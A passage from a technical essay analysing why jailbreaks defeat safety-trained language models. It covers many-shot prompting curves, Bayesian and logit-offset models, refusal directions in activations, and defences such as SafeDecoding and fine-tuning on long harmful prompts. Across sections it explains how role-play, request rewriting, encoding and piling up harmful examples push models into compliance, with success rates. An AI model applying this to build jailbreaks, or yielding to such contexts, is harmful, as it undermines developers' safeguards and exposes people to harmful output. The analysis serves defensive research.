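The prompt that the theorem guarantees may also be too long for a model with a short context window. The formula gives an upper limit on the length needed, though, so prompts that are much shorter may exist. The theorem doesn't give an attacker a way to find the prompt, because the proof draws it from a source that outsiders can't isolate, although the fine-tuned copy shows that a substitute can work.

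Finally, the result covers only the model's next sentence. A bad next sentence could be a compliant opening with nothing harmful after it, although the prefilling experiments suggest that most of the models tested would continue with harmful content.

### A power law in the number of examples

In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) filled prompts with up to hundreds of exchanges in which an assistant gives harmful answers, then asked a new question. Claude 2.0 gave none of the targeted harmful answers after 5 examples, but gave them consistently after 256. On requests about malicious uses, the rate of harmful answers was still rising when prompts reached nearly 70,000 tokens. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B showed the same trend on questions about malevolent personality traits, and about 128 examples were enough to get harmful answers from all of them.

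Rates near zero hide most of the change, so Anil and colleagues also recorded the probability of particular harmful answers. Its average negative logarithm followed a power law:

−average ln P( harmful answer | n examples ) = C · n^(−s) + K

C sets the height of the curve, and its logarithm is called the intercept. The exponent s describes how quickly the examples take effect, and K is the level the curve approaches as the number of examples grows. When K is zero, the curve is a straight line with slope −s on logarithmic axes.

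A lower exponent protects a model much more than a higher intercept does. If the harmful answer is a single word, K is zero, the intercept C is 7.8 and the exponent s is 0.5, the word reaches a 50% chance after about 127 examples. Doubling C raises that number to about 507, while halving s raises it to about 16,000.

Anil and colleagues tracked the intercept and exponent while models went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The intercept rose, so harmful answers became less likely without examples, but the exponent did not fall. (The intercept decreases according to one caption but increases according to the text, as it should if harmful answers became less likely.) Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family had higher exponents, so they needed fewer examples.

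The same kind of curve appeared on harmless tasks, such as answering trivia questions. This suggests that the examples work through in-context learning, a model's general ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. If so, it may be hard to block harmful uses of that ability without weakening it for other tasks.

These measurements don't isolate the log-odds of complying, because they cover the exact wording of a whole answer. On the insult task, the negative log-probabilities were above 100 nats. A low probability of complying could not plausibly account for a number that large, so most of it must come from the many ways of wording an insult. Examples reduce the total partly by teaching the model the style of the answers. The exponent therefore reflects both how quickly the model learns to imitate the answers and how quickly it becomes more likely to comply.

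### Can training slow the build-up?

Ordinary safety data contains few prompts full of harmful examples, so Anil and colleagues tried adding some. They fine-tuned a model to respond harmlessly after up to 10 harmful examples, then tested it with up to 30. The intercept rose again, but the exponent and K hardly changed. Reinforcement learning on similar prompts, using a smaller Claude 2.0 model, had the same result. The results were qualitatively the same even when such prompts made up as much as half of the training mix.

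After enough supervised fine-tuning, adding examples of harmless answers to the context no longer made harmless answers more likely, presumably because the model already gave them without any examples.

In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) got a different result for the harmful curve. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on about 4,000 examples, including prompts with 8 to 65 harmful exchanges followed by an appropriate response. Ordinary conversations and number puzzles in the training data helped preserve its other abilities. They then tested the model with up to 48 harmful exchanges.

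On insults, the slope of the logged score rose from −0.013 before this training to +0.001 after it, so extra examples no longer helped the attack. The slope also ended up slightly above zero on two sets of harmful questions not used in the training. On harmful questions from the training source, it became flatter but stayed negative, at −0.011.

The change is easier to see in the responses. Ackerman and Panickssery had GPT-4 Turbo judge 100 responses at each length. The table gives the share it judged inappropriate on the insult task, and the log-odds calculated by treating each share as a probability.

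| Examples in the prompt | Before training | Log-odds | After training | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | −3.9 | 3% | −3.5 |
| 4 | 42% | −0.3 | 2% | −3.9 |
| 48 | 97% | +3.5 | 3% | −3.5 |

The two versions behave almost identically without examples. Forty-eight examples raise the original model's log-odds by about 7.4 nats but leave the trained model's unchanged. The training therefore reduced the effect of the examples rather than lowering the starting log-odds.

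So training can lower the slope, at least in one small model. Ackerman and Panickssery say they succeeded where Anil and colleagues failed because they trained on prompts with imitation markers for the user's and assistant's turns as well as prompts with the real ones. Without the imitations, they say, the trained model didn't generalise beyond its training set.

Prompt length is another possible reason. Anil and colleagues tested their model on prompts up to three times as long as those in its training, while Ackerman and Panickssery tested only lengths that their training had covered. Recovery training on short harmful openings had the same weakness. From the remaining slope on one dataset, Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that the jailbreak would begin to work on their trained model at about 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens. Many models now accept far longer prompts.

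The training did not make the model refuse innocent requests more often, and the model could still learn a new task from examples. But in long harmless conversations, AI judges preferred the original model's replies more often than the trained model's. On one set of friendly exchanges, GPT-4 preferred the original 59% of the time and the trained version 20%.

### A lower prior or weaker evidence?

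Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, tried to separate the two effects by fitting a curve with a term for each. Suppose that a prompt contains n examples of a harmful behaviour. The probability of another example of it is:

P(next example) = ( ρ_h · p_h^(En+1) + ρ_o · p_o^(En+1) ) / ( ρ_h · p_h^(En) + ρ_o · p_o^(En) )

Here ρ_h is the prior weight of the harmful behaviour and ρ_o that of the alternatives. The numbers p_h and p_o are the probabilities that each of them gives to a harmful example. E (K in the original) measures how efficiently the model learns from an example. The formula is an average of p_h and p_o, weighted by how likely each behaviour is after n examples. Those weights follow the same sum as before:

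log-odds of the harmful behaviour = ln( ρ_h / ρ_o ) + E · n · ln( p_h / p_o )

If safety training lowers only the prior, the log-odds start lower but climb at the same rate. To stop the climb, training would have to reduce E or bring p_h and p_o closer together.

Arora and colleagues fitted the curve to the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, using requests from HarmBench and three sets of questions about undesirable personality traits. The tuned version had a lower prior for the harmful behaviours, but with enough examples the weight on the harmful behaviour approached 100% in both versions. They conclude that instruction tuning changes only the prior, not the model's knowledge of the behaviour.

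The result doesn't fully support the conclusion that the rate of learning was unchanged. The weight approaches 100% at any positive rate, so a model that learned half as fast would also get there, only later. Saturation shows only that training didn't reduce the evidence to zero, whereas Ackerman and Panickssery's training nearly did so for insults.

Experiments on toy models suggest that the training method matters. Arora and colleagues trained small networks on text from five artificial sources, then fine-tuned them to favour one. Modest amounts of supervised fine-tuning moved the prior sharply towards that source without changing much of what the networks had learned about the other four. Larger networks needed more fine-tuning before the prior moved. DPO moved the prior too, but it also lowered the probabilities of typical text from all the sources, including the favoured one. This resembles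 DPO's tendency to make both preferred and rejected responses less likely.

All of these interpretations depend on the Bayesian curve being the right one, and the data barely distinguish it from its rivals. Arora and colleagues compared it with a power law, a power law with an extra parameter that bounds it, and a logistic curve. They divided each curve's typical error by the average observed probability:

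| Curve | Error on seven real models | Error when predicting the rest of a toy model's curve from its first 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 0.163 | 0.049 |
| Logistic | 0.160 | 0.081 |
| Bounded power law | 0.164 | 0.114 |
| Power law | 0.168 | 0.062 |

The Bayesian curve extrapolated best from a few examples, but only in toy models. On real models, most of the differences were not statistically significant. Arora and colleagues therefore don't claim to have proved that language models are Bayesian. A Bayesian learner would produce an S-shaped rise, but so would many other processes.

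### Predicting the tipping point

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, used a simpler formula that allows for diminishing returns. It also includes activation steering, which means adding a pattern such as the refusal direction to the model's internal activations. The formula is:

log-odds = a·m + b + γ · N^(1−α)

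*N* is the number of examples, and *b* is the log-odds with no examples and no steering. The steering has strength *m*, and each unit of strength adds *a* nats to the log-odds. The symbols α and γ have new meanings here, with γ scaling the evidence and α controlling how quickly additional examples lose their effect. If α were 0, every example would add γ nats.

The exponent comes from the power laws in earlier work. If the nth example contributes A · n^(−α) nats, N examples contribute approximately the integral of that expression, γ · N^(1−α), where γ = A / (1 − α).

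Setting the log-odds to zero gives the number of examples at which the behaviour becomes more likely than not:

N\* = ( −(a·m + b) / γ )^( 1/(1−α) )

With b at the running example's −7.8, no steering, and illustrative values of 1 for γ and 0.4 for α, the first example in the context adds 1 nat, the tenth about 0.24 and the hundredth about 0.1. The crossover comes at 7.8^(1/0.6), or about 31 examples. If more safety training doubled the deficit to −15.6, the crossover would come at about 97 examples.

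| Examples | Evidence, in nats | Chance of compliance, b = −7.8 | Chance of compliance, b = −15.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.04% | 0.00002% |
| 10 | 4.0 | 2.1% | 0.0009% |
| 31 | 7.8 | 51% | 0.04% |
| 50 | 10.5 | 93% | 0.6% |
| 97 | 15.6 | 99.96% | 49% |
| 200 | 24.0 | over 99.99% | 99.98% |

The evidence builds up smoothly, but the chance of compliance in the third column rises from 2% at 10 examples to 93% at 50. Anyone who tested this model with 10 examples would have seen it refuse almost every time.

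Diminishing returns also mean that each extra nat of safety training takes more examples to overcome. If every example added a full nat, doubling the deficit would double the crossover, from about 8 examples to 16. With α at 0.4, doubling the deficit roughly triples the crossover, and with α at 0.6, the crossover would rise from 170 examples to about 960.

Halving γ would also move the crossover from 31 examples to 97, because the formula depends only on the ratio of the deficit to γ. A developer who knew only the crossover couldn't tell whether training had lowered the starting point or weakened the evidence from the examples. To tell which, the developer would also need the log-odds with no examples, which is why the zero-example row in Ackerman and Panickssery's results is informative.

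### How well does the formula fit?

Bigelow and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct whether it would make a given statement. Their prompts included up to 128 example answers typical of a person with a particular trait, such as psychopathy, narcissism or the belief that life has no meaning. They also tested many steering strengths, and read the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" directly from the model. Because each answer is one word, the measurements avoid the problem of wording that affects whole responses.

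For each of the five traits, they fitted a, b, γ and α to the average behaviour. On data that they had held out of the fitting, predicted and actual probabilities had a correlation of 0.98, averaged across the traits. For the crossover points it was 0.97. The results in other models were similar:

| Model | Correlation for probabilities | Correlation for crossovers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.98 | 0.97 |
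| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.97 | 0.97 |

In Llama 3.1 70B the correlation for probabilities was again 0.98, and the model showed the traits after only a few examples. The formula fit less well for traits that Llama 3.1 8B already tended to express, such as an interest in science, where the correlation was 0.87.

These figures are impressive for a formula with four parameters, but they are a weaker test of the effect of longer prompts. The held-out data contained new steering strengths, but the formula had already been fitted to the full range of prompt lengths. Predicting the behaviour at 128 examples from the first 10 would be harder, and closer to what a developer would want to know. A high correlation also shows only that the predictions rise and fall with the data, so they could still be consistently too high or too low.

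The sum holds only within limits. Strong steering eventually stopped working, and the answers drifted towards 50–50 even after many examples. In another small model, Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect. A model that agrees with a statement about psychopathy also would not necessarily give harmful instructions. Answering "Yes" is a one-word change of opinion, whereas safety training specifically targets a chat model's refusal openings.

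The formula also conflicts with the power law its exponent comes from. Under the formula, once the log-odds are well above zero, the negative log-probability of the behaviour shrinks roughly as e^(−γ·N^(1−α)), which eventually falls faster than any power of N. Since the rival curves came so close in the comparison by Arora and colleagues, each may fit well over the range that researchers have measured but be unreliable beyond it.

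### Is it really evidence?

Another explanation is that the examples act as a kind of temporary training. In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that putting harmful examples in the context changes a model's internal activations roughly as fine-tuning on them would. They tracked the activations for a fixed harmful question in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B as the number of examples grew from 1 to 16. The activations moved steadily from the region typical of harmful requests to that typical of harmless ones.

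This explains where in the model the change might happen, which the Bayesian formulas leave out. After 16 examples, the model's activations on the question resemble those on a question that doesn't call for a refusal. But this drift fits the Bayesian account just as well, because accumulating evidence could appear as activations that move in one direction.

The mathematical argument for the fine-tuning account is weaker than the measurements. Chen and colleagues approximate the shift in the activations with a formula that averages the examples' gradients. An average doesn't grow when more examples of the same kind are added, so the formula doesn't explain why longer prompts work better unless the step size grows with the number of examples. They also propose adding one example of a refusal after the user's question as a defence, and report that it makes attacks much less successful. In Bayesian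 terms, one refusal would have to be much stronger evidence than one harmful answer, which is possible if safety training has made refusals very distinctive.

*Constitutional adapters* (2026) cites earlier work in which long, harmless contexts weakened safety behaviour by themselves. Neither account easily explains this, because harmless text isn't evidence for an ill-behaved source and doesn't resemble training on harmful answers.

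In the paper's experiments, a system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, protected a model well in short contexts but less well as padding made the context longer. Eventually the model did worse with the system prompt than without it. Under the theorem by Wolf and colleagues, a protective prompt should keep its effect until opposing evidence outweighs it, however much neutral text intervenes. One possible reason for the decline is that models pay less attention to the system prompt as a conversation grows. Defences that acted on the activations at every token, including steering towards refusal, remained effective at all the lengths tested.

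A long jailbreak prompt may therefore both add evidence for compliance and weaken whatever in the context favoured refusal. Experiments that only add harmful examples can't separate these effects, because every extra example also makes the prompt longer. Replacing some of the examples with harmless text of the same length would show how much of the rise in log-odds comes from length alone.

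## Is the change a fixed bias added to the logits?

A fixed bias describes the effect of safety training only over a narrow range of contexts. For one harmful request, training may lower the log-odds of compliance by a similar amount in a short prompt and a somewhat longer one. It hardly lowers them for harmless requests, so the size of the reduction must depend on whether the model detects harm. A context can therefore make the model comply either by raising the log-odds enough to offset the reduction, or by hiding the harm so that most of the reduction never occurs.

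### Three meanings of "additive"

The logits of an aligned model always equal those of its base model plus a difference. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) writes this out as:

tuned logits = base logits + (tuned logits − base logits)

This holds for any two models with the same vocabulary, however they were trained, because the base logits cancel. Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, explain in terms of RLHF that any fine-tuned model is the optimal solution for some reward, because β times the model's own offset is always such a reward. Additivity in this sense is true of every model, so we can't learn anything about safety training from it.

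The constant-offset model makes a claim that could be false:

aligned log-odds = base log-odds − c, with the same c in every context

If the change were a fixed bias c added to the logits, we could measure c on a single prompt and then predict the aligned model's refusals on every other prompt by adding c to the base model's logits.

A third, more practical claim is that offsets transfer between models. Adding the logit difference between a small chat model and its base to a large base model's logits might make the large model behave something like a large chat model. The offset doesn't have to be constant, because software can recalculate it for each new context.

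### Borrowing an offset from a smaller model

Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, tested transfer on Meta's Llama 2 models. At every token, they calculated:

combined logits = large base + (small chat − small base)

The offset came from the 7B models, and the large base model had 13B or 70B parameters. The ToxiGen benchmark gives a model a list of hateful statements and measures how often it produces toxic text in response. Another benchmark consists of arithmetic word problems.

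| System | Toxic responses | Arithmetic problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 7B chat | 0.0% | 23.0% |
| 70B base | 67.4% | 9.6% |
| 70B base with the 7B offset | 0.0% | 32.0% |
| 70B chat | 0.0% | 51.8% |

Averaged over five measures, the borrowed offset closed 88% of the gap between the base model and its chat version at 70B, and 91% at 13B.

The results are good evidence that offsets transfer, but weak evidence about the size of the safety offset. The same sum can be written as the small chat model plus the difference between the two base models. Suppose the log-odds of compliance are −7.8 for the small chat model, +2.2 for its base and +3 for the large base. The combined log-odds are then −7.0, close to those of the small chat model, which gave no toxic responses by itself. The combination would therefore probably have scored well even if real training gives a 70B model a very different offset.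 All three tuned systems also scored zero, which hides any differences in their log-odds.

Offsets can also transfer between model families. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* took the difference between the instruction-tuned and base versions of OLMo 2 1B and added it to Llama 3.1 8B, working byte by byte. The combination consistently beat both the Llama base model and the small tuned model.

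Mitchell and colleagues trained one copy of Llama 2 7B to be helpful and another to be harmless, then added a weighted average of the two offsets to the base model. As they shifted the weight from one offset to the other, GPT-4's ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness traded off smoothly. Many rules other than addition would also produce a smooth trade-off.

### Multiplying the offset

If RLHF reached its ideal solution, halving β would double the difference between the offsets of any two responses. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, use this to imitate retraining with a different β. They multiply the offset by a number λ during generation:

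logits = reference + λ · (aligned − reference)

In the running example, the log-odds start at +2.2 and the offset is −10, so the new log-odds are 2.2 − 10λ. The chance of compliance is 90% when λ is 0, 63% when it is 1/6 and 0.04% when it is 1.

One example of the effect is a request to Zephyr 7B, a small open chat model, for help with credit-card fraud. With the multiplier λ at 0, the model complied. At 1/6 it expressed disapproval and then gave a general overview, and at 1 it warned the user against the idea. At 10 the text began to lose coherence, probably because the offset covers every token in the vocabulary, so a large multiplier also exaggerates small errors in wording.

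That is a single example, but Liu, Guo and colleagues ran a larger test using summaries of Reddit posts. They retrained a model with several values of β and compared each version with the scaled offset. The win rates agreed closely, even when λ was above 1. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) trains a model to reproduce the mixed predictions, which avoids running two models at once.

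Scaling the offset is exact only for whole responses, and scaling it token by token can give a different result. In the version of the running example where 1% of the base model's compliant openings turn into refusals, the ideal model opens compliantly 8.3% of the time and then nearly always refuses. Retraining with half the β would not change that rate, because refusing after a compliant opening earns the same reward as refusing at once. Doubling the offset at each token would cut the rate to 0.09%. The scaled model would therefore refuse earlier than the retrained one, although both would almost never give a harmful answer.

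Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *SafeDecoding*, built a defence on a related sum. They fine-tuned a copy of each model on refusals of 36 harmful requests, then mixed the two models' probabilities over a shortlist of tokens that both ranked highly:

new probability = original + 3 · (fine-tuned − original)

If the original model refused 2% of the time and the copy 20%, the mixture would refuse 56% of the time. The defence applies only to the first two tokens, because using it for the whole response could make the model too cautious with ordinary requests.

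On Vicuna 7B, an open chat model with weak safety training, the defence cut the success rates of six attacks from 40–100% to 0–9%. The model's score on a general helpfulness benchmark fell only from 6.70 to 6.63 out of 10. Xu and colleagues used a keyword search to judge whether an attack had succeeded, so a response that refused and then complied would have counted as a refusal. They report that 31 of 250 responses did this, but GPT-4's harm ratings also fell sharply, so most of the improvement is probably real.

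SafeDecoding adds probabilities rather than logits, so the resulting change in log-odds varies with the starting probabilities and isn't evidence for a constant offset. It does show that a defence may need to alter only a small part of a response. Even under a successful attack, refusal openings such as "I" and "Sorry" were among Vicuna's most likely first tokens, so a moderate increase in their probability was enough to restore them.

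### What long prompts suggest

A fixed bias would lower the log-odds of compliance by the same amount at every prompt length, and each example in the prompt would still raise them by as much as it did before training. The power law that Anil and colleagues measured seems to fit this, since safety training raised its intercept without reducing its exponent.

A fixed bias matches the higher intercept only roughly, because the power law describes the negative log-probability of a harmful answer, and a higher intercept multiplies that quantity instead of adding to it. If the answer is a single word, the exponent is 0.5 and training doubles C from 7.8 to 15.6, then training lowers the word's log-probability by 7.8 nats with one example in the prompt, but by only 0.78 with 100. An unchanged exponent therefore means that the model still learns from the examples, but also that the offset shrinks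 as they accumulate.

Training on long harmful prompts can produce an offset that depends almost entirely on the context. The offset from Ackerman and Panickssery's extra training was close to zero with no examples in the prompt and about −7 nats with 48.

### Harmless requests

The clearest evidence against a constant offset is that aligned models answer ordinary questions. If the base model answers a harmless request 99.75% of the time, its log-odds of answering are +6. A constant offset of −10 nats would lower them to −4, and the aligned model would refuse 98% of the time.

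Real models behave very differently. If we treat the average refusal rates that Kissane and colleagues measured as probabilities, training changed the log-odds of complying by about −2.3 nats on harmful requests and by roughly zero on harmless ones, which base and chat models both refused about 3% of the time. If training had instead added a constant offset of −10, a chat model that refused 3% of harmless requests would need a base model that refused about one in 700,000.

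A better simple model multiplies the push by how harmful the request appears to the network:

aligned log-odds = base log-odds − c · h

Here h is near 1 when the model classifies a request as harmful and near 0 when it classifies it as harmless. Suppose c is 10 and the log-odds of complying with a harmful request start at +2.2. With h at 1, they fall to −7.8. If a change of wording cuts h to 0.2, they rise to +0.2 and the model complies 55% of the time, even if the new wording gives no evidence that the assistant is the sort that complies.

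This also explains over-refusal, since an innocent question with alarming words in it may get a high h.

### The refusal direction

Interpretability research, which studies a network's internal activations, gives some idea of what h might correspond to. At each layer, a model represents each token as a long list of numbers, or vector. Arditi and colleagues averaged these vectors over harmful prompts and over harmless ones, at the chat-format tokens that follow the user's instruction, and took the difference:

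refusal direction = average for harmful prompts − average for harmless prompts

Removing this direction stops chat models from refusing, and adding it makes them refuse even harmless requests.

Adding the direction nearly implements the constant-offset model. Apart from a rescaling step, the final logits are a linear function of the last layer's activations, so adding a fixed vector there would change each logit by about the same amount in every context. Adding it in an earlier layer has a less predictable effect because later layers process it further. In either case, adding the direction regardless of the request makes a model refuse harmless questions, as expected from the argument about ordinary questions. An aligned model avoids this because its activations move along the direction mainly when a request looks harmful.

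### Recognising harm and refusing

The refusal direction is computed by comparing harmful and harmless prompts, so it could represent either recognizing harm or deciding to refuse. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that models represent the two separately. At the last token of the user's instruction, activations grouped by whether the request was harmful. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the chat-format markers, they grouped by whether the model went on to refuse. Removing those markers made refusals much less common, which suggests that the model often decides to refuse while processing them.

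One experiment to separate harmfulness from refusal added a question to harmless instructions, asking whether the request could cause harm, with "Certainly" and "No" as the possible answers. Pushing the activations along a harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing them along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

The experiment shows that the two directions have different effects. It is weaker evidence that the refusal direction doesn't change the model's judgment of harm, because "No" is also a natural way to refuse. When a reader of the researchers' online summary asked about this ambiguity, the researchers replied that the direction may simply promote refusal words without making the model decline in any deeper sense.

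Some jailbreaks reduced the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal high. In the simple formula, h barely changed but c shrank, so a single number for "how harmful the request looks" isn't enough either. Models also sometimes refuse requests that they represent as harmless.

Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, looked at this layer by layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, the harmfulness and refusal directions were most alike around layer 12 and nearly at right angles by layer 27. At layer 27, successful attacks of three types left different traces in the prompt:

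| Type of attack | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play | Active | Suppressed |
| Rewriting of the request | Suppressed | Active |
| Disguise as code | Suppressed | Suppressed |

The rewritten requests in the second row activated the refusal direction and still succeeded, so the direction's activation at one layer evidently doesn't determine the log-odds of compliance. This result fits poorly with Chua and colleagues' conclusion that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction before the response begins.

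The harmfulness signal returned once the model had begun a harmful answer, strongly for the role-play and rewriting attacks and more weakly for the code disguise. But models with shallow alignment seldom refuse after a compliant opening. Chua and colleagues therefore trained models to activate the refusal direction together with the harmfulness direction, both in the prompt and during the response. Average attack success on Llama 3.1 8B fell by a factor of 4.7, a change in log-odds of at least 1.5 nats, and over-refusal did not increase. The training also included ordinary refusal examples, which may account for part of the gain.

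### Restoring refusal with a few changes

If a jailbreak works by hiding harm, undoing a few changes inside the model should bring the refusal back. Kumar and Ahuja (2026) tested this in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* with a method called LOCA. It starts with a plain request that the model refuses and a jailbreak version that succeeds. A separate network, a sparse autoencoder, breaks the model's activations into features that people can often interpret, such as one that responds to violent or illegal requests.

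LOCA then works through a loop:

1. It estimates, for each feature at each token of the jailbreak prompt, how much closer the first-token prediction would come to the refusal if that feature took its value from the plain request. The measure of closeness is the KL divergence.
2. It makes the single most promising change.
3. It recalculates all the estimates and repeats.

Restoring the refusal opening took six to eight changes on average in an early layer of Llama 3.1 8B, and about nine in the middle layers of Gemma 3 27B. Two earlier methods usually failed even after 20 changes.

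In one case, a prompt had gotten Llama to help with buying illegal weapons, and two changes in a middle layer restored the refusal. One strengthened a feature that responds to harmful requests, and the other weakened a feature that responds to harmless requests about writing code. This suggests that the jailbreak had made the request look less harmful and more like ordinary programming help. The changes in an earlier layer were harder to interpret. Restoring the refusal there took five changes, and the last strengthened a feature associated with harmless questions, which should have made refusal less likely.

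So the refusal mechanism was intact in these cases, but the jailbreak prompt had failed to trigger it. However, LOCA searches thousands of features for changes that restore the first token of the refusal, so it may find a way to cause refusal other than the one the jailbreak blocked. Restoring the first token also doesn't guarantee that the whole answer is a refusal, and Kumar and Ahuja report cases where it wasn't.

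The loop provides some evidence against simple addition. The method worked less well on Gemma 2 2B when Kumar and Ahuja chose all the changes at once, using only the initial estimates. How much one change helped depended on which others had already been made, as it would in any network whose later layers combine features non-linearly.

### One mechanism or several?

A single number for h would be most useful if all jailbreaks acted on the same internal signal, and researchers disagree about whether they do. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2026) calculated how each of many jailbreak types shifts a model's activations away from those for the plain request. The shifts pointed in broadly similar directions. Subtracting the shift for one type also stopped many successful attacks of other types, far more than subtracting a random vector of the same size did.

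The jailbreaks shared a lower harmfulness signal. But removing the harmfulness direction from the shifts made them only slightly less similar, so the shifts must have had something else in common. The size of the drop in harmfulness also had no clear relationship to how often an attack succeeded. If this drop were the whole explanation, larger drops should have produced more compliance.

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, studied 10,800 jailbreak attempts covering 35 attack methods and reached a different conclusion. They trained small classifiers (probes) to predict from the activations at the end of a prompt whether the attack would succeed. The probes' accuracy ranged from 70% to more than 80% on attack methods included in their training data. On methods absent from that data, average accuracy was typically below 70%, and some probes did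 worse than chance.

Both findings can be true. Subtracting a typical jailbreak shift moves the activations back towards those of a plain harmful request, which could restore refusal regardless of what had prevented it. Kirch and colleagues asked which prompts succeed, and that can depend on details that differ between methods.

They also used the probes to alter the activations and make compliance more or less likely. Non-linear probes produced larger and more reliable changes than linear ones. This suggests that the effect of one prompt feature depends on the others. If so, adding up a fixed number of nats for each feature would not predict the log-odds accurately.

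The training objective also affects how models refuse. When Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B were fine-tuned from their base versions with three objectives on matched data, plain supervised fine-tuning and a preference-based method led to similar refusal directions, while supervised fine-tuning on worked reasoning led to a distinct one. In Llama, the components with the largest effect on refusal also changed, from attention heads, which carry information between tokens, to the parts that process each token separately. The resulting models were vulnerable to different types of attack, but with so few models this is only a correlation. Two models that refuse plain requests equally often may therefore have quite different offsets when the requests are reworded.

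### Position and temperature

In models with shallow alignment, an offset measured at the start of a response doesn't carry over to later tokens. The offset is also uneven on ordinary answers. In their proxy-tuning experiments, Liu, Han and colleagues found that, for equations in arithmetic solutions, adding the offset raised the probability of the chosen token by an average of 0.13 to the left of the equals sign, where the model has to set up the reasoning, and 0.06 to the right, where only one answer is correct.

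Training may also change how confident a model is in general, in the way that a lower sampling temperature does. Temperature divides every logit by the same number, so it multiplies the differences between them. Doubling it would halve both the log-odds between two tokens and any offset measured on them. If training sharpens a model's predictions by a factor k as well as pushing against compliance, the relationship becomes:

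aligned log-odds = k · base log-odds − c

One prompt isn't enough to determine k. Suppose the log-odds of complying with a harmful request are +2.2 in the base model and −7.8 in the aligned one. Both k = 1 with c = 10 and k = 1.5 with c = 11.1 would explain this. If a context then raises the base model's log-odds by 5 nats, the aligned model's log-odds rise to −2.8 (6% compliance) in the first case and −0.3 (43% compliance) in the second.

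A model with sharper predictions can refuse the plain request just as firmly and yet comply after less jailbreak context, because each nat of evidence shifts its log-odds further. This might partly explain why Wolf and colleagues estimated five times as much evidence per sentence in a chat model as in its pretrained version. One could check for a fixed bias by plotting the aligned model's log-odds against the base model's over many prompts. A constant offset would produce a straight line with a slope of 1.

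### Outweighed or switched off?

An aligned model's behaviour doesn't reveal whether a context outweighed the offset or prevented it, but running the base model on the same prompt can. Both contexts in this example lead to 90% compliance:

| Prompt | Base log-odds | Offset | Aligned log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | +2.2 | −10 | −7.8 |
| With a context that adds evidence for compliance | +12.2 | −10 | +2.2 |
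| With a context that hides the harm | +2.2 | 0 | +2.2 |

Most real contexts probably do some of both. Many-shot prompts seem the most likely to act purely as evidence, but Chen and colleagues found that adding harmful examples also moved a model's activations towards those of harmless requests. Base models also refuse some harmful requests, so disguising a request may raise their log-odds of a harmful opening too.

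The constant-offset model should predict well when the request, the position in the response and the sampling temperature stay the same, and the context changes how willing the assistant seems without making the request look less harmful. One measurement of the offset is then enough to estimate roughly how much evidence a longer prompt would have to supply. The estimate gets less reliable the more that prompt differs from the one used for the measurement.

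Assuming a fixed bias misleads when the context changes how the model interprets the request. A developer who measured an offset of −10 nats on plain harmful requests and assumed the same offset for disguised ones would expect compliance 0.04% of the time. If the disguise removed the offset completely, the true figure would be 90%, and further testing on plain requests would not reveal the difference.

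## What decides whether a particular context wins?

A context wins when it lifts the log-odds of compliance above zero, by adding evidence for compliance, by hiding the harm in the request, or both. A single ledger covers both routes:

log-odds of compliance = base log-odds + e − c · h

The new term, e, is the evidence for compliance that the context adds, in nats. The base log-odds now refer to the plain request, while c is still the full training offset and h is how strongly the aligned model recognises the harm, from 0 to 1. In the running example the base log-odds are +2.2 and c is 10. A context that leaves recognition intact needs more than 7.8 nats of evidence to win, and one that adds no evidence has to lower h below 0.22. A context can also do some of each:

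| Context | h | e | Log-odds | Chance of compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 1 | 0 | −7.8 | 0.04% |
| Adds some evidence | 1 | 4 | −3.8 | 2.2% |
| Partly hides the harm | 0.6 | 0 | −3.8 | 2.2% |
| Does both | 0.6 | 4 | +0.2 | 55% |

Either change alone leaves the model refusing about 98% of the time, but together they make compliance more likely than refusal. A developer who tested them one at a time could easily conclude that the model resists both.

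The sum is a simplification, because the effects of different prompt features can depend on one another.

### Competing objectives and mismatched generalization

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), the best-known account of why jailbreaks work, also proposes two ways that safety training fails. The first, "competing objectives", occurs when a prompt sets a model's training to follow instructions and continue text plausibly against its training to be safe. The second, "mismatched generalization", occurs when a request lies outside the safety training data but within the much broader range of text the model can understand.

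Competing objectives correspond roughly to e in the ledger, and mismatched generalization to a lower h. To test their account, Wei and colleagues tried 30 types of prompt on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 and labelled the answers by hand. They used 32 harmful requests based on OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety testing. GPT-4 complied with 3% of the plain requests and Claude with none.

Instructions that favoured a compliant opening raised GPT-4's rate to 22%, but only to 6% when a neutral greeting replaced the compliant words. Instructions that discouraged the usual wording of refusals raised it to 25%, and reversing those instructions lowered it to 0%. So the effect came from pressure on particular openings, not just from adding instructions. Encoding the text, which should mainly affect recognition, raised the rate to 34%.

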